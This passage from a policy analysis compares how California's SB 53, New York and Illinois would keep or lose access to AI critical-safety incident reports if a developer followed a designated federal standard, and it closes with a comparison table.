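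If Cal OES had designated such a standard and the hospital developer had chosen to follow it, the developer would report the incident to the Commerce Department and not to Cal OES. Cal OES would have no report to review or refer to the attorney general. The incident would be missing from the state's yearly report, which covers only incidents that Cal OES has reviewed.

Designating a federal standard could also remove SB 53's 24-hour warning requirement for immediate danger, unless the standard contains a similar duty. In the copy of the law at Counsel Stack, that requirement is in the same section as the ordinary reporting duty. A developer that follows the designated standard counts as complying with the whole section. Cal OES should check whether a federal standard has a similar duty before designating it.

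Cal OES would still receive summaries of the risks from internal use, because a different section requires them. It could also receive reports from employees and members of the public, including the hospital's staff. If one of these reports described the intrusion, the office's cybersecurity unit could still warn other hospitals.

The attorney general might have the report when Cal OES didn't, because the July FRONTIER Act would let him opt in to receive federal incident reports. SB 53 lets him send reports of critical safety incidents to appropriate state agencies, so he could try to pass the hospital report to Cal OES if federal confidentiality rules allowed it.

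New York would lose much less, because the DFS office would still get its copy of each federal report, as Davis Wright Tremaine explains, and could share or refer it as before. If the federal form covered more than New York's, the office would learn more than it does now.

The office might have more trouble asking for the rest. If it had made a rule requiring a second report after 30 days, the developer could reply that it had opted out of all the state's reporting requirements, including that one. The office could argue that the clause replaces only the initial report.

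| If the developer follows a designated federal standard | California | New York | Illinois |
|---|---|---|---|
| Does the state still receive the incident report? | No, unless a federal agency or the attorney general shares it | Yes, a copy | No, unless a federal agency shares it |
| Does it still receive summaries of internal-use risk? | Yes | Yes | Probably not, since the developer counts as complying with the whole act |
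| Can it refer the incident to others? | It would first have to obtain a report | Yes | It would first have to obtain a report |
| Can it require more information by rule? | No | Perhaps, but the developer could object | No |
| Can the attorney general still use older laws? | Yes | Yes | Yes |

The state agencies have the most influence before they designate a federal standard. Cal OES and the DFS office can choose whether to designate one, so either could first ask the federal agency to promise to share reports and answer follow-up questions. Illinois's agency must designate any federal standard that meets the conditions, so it has much less leverage.
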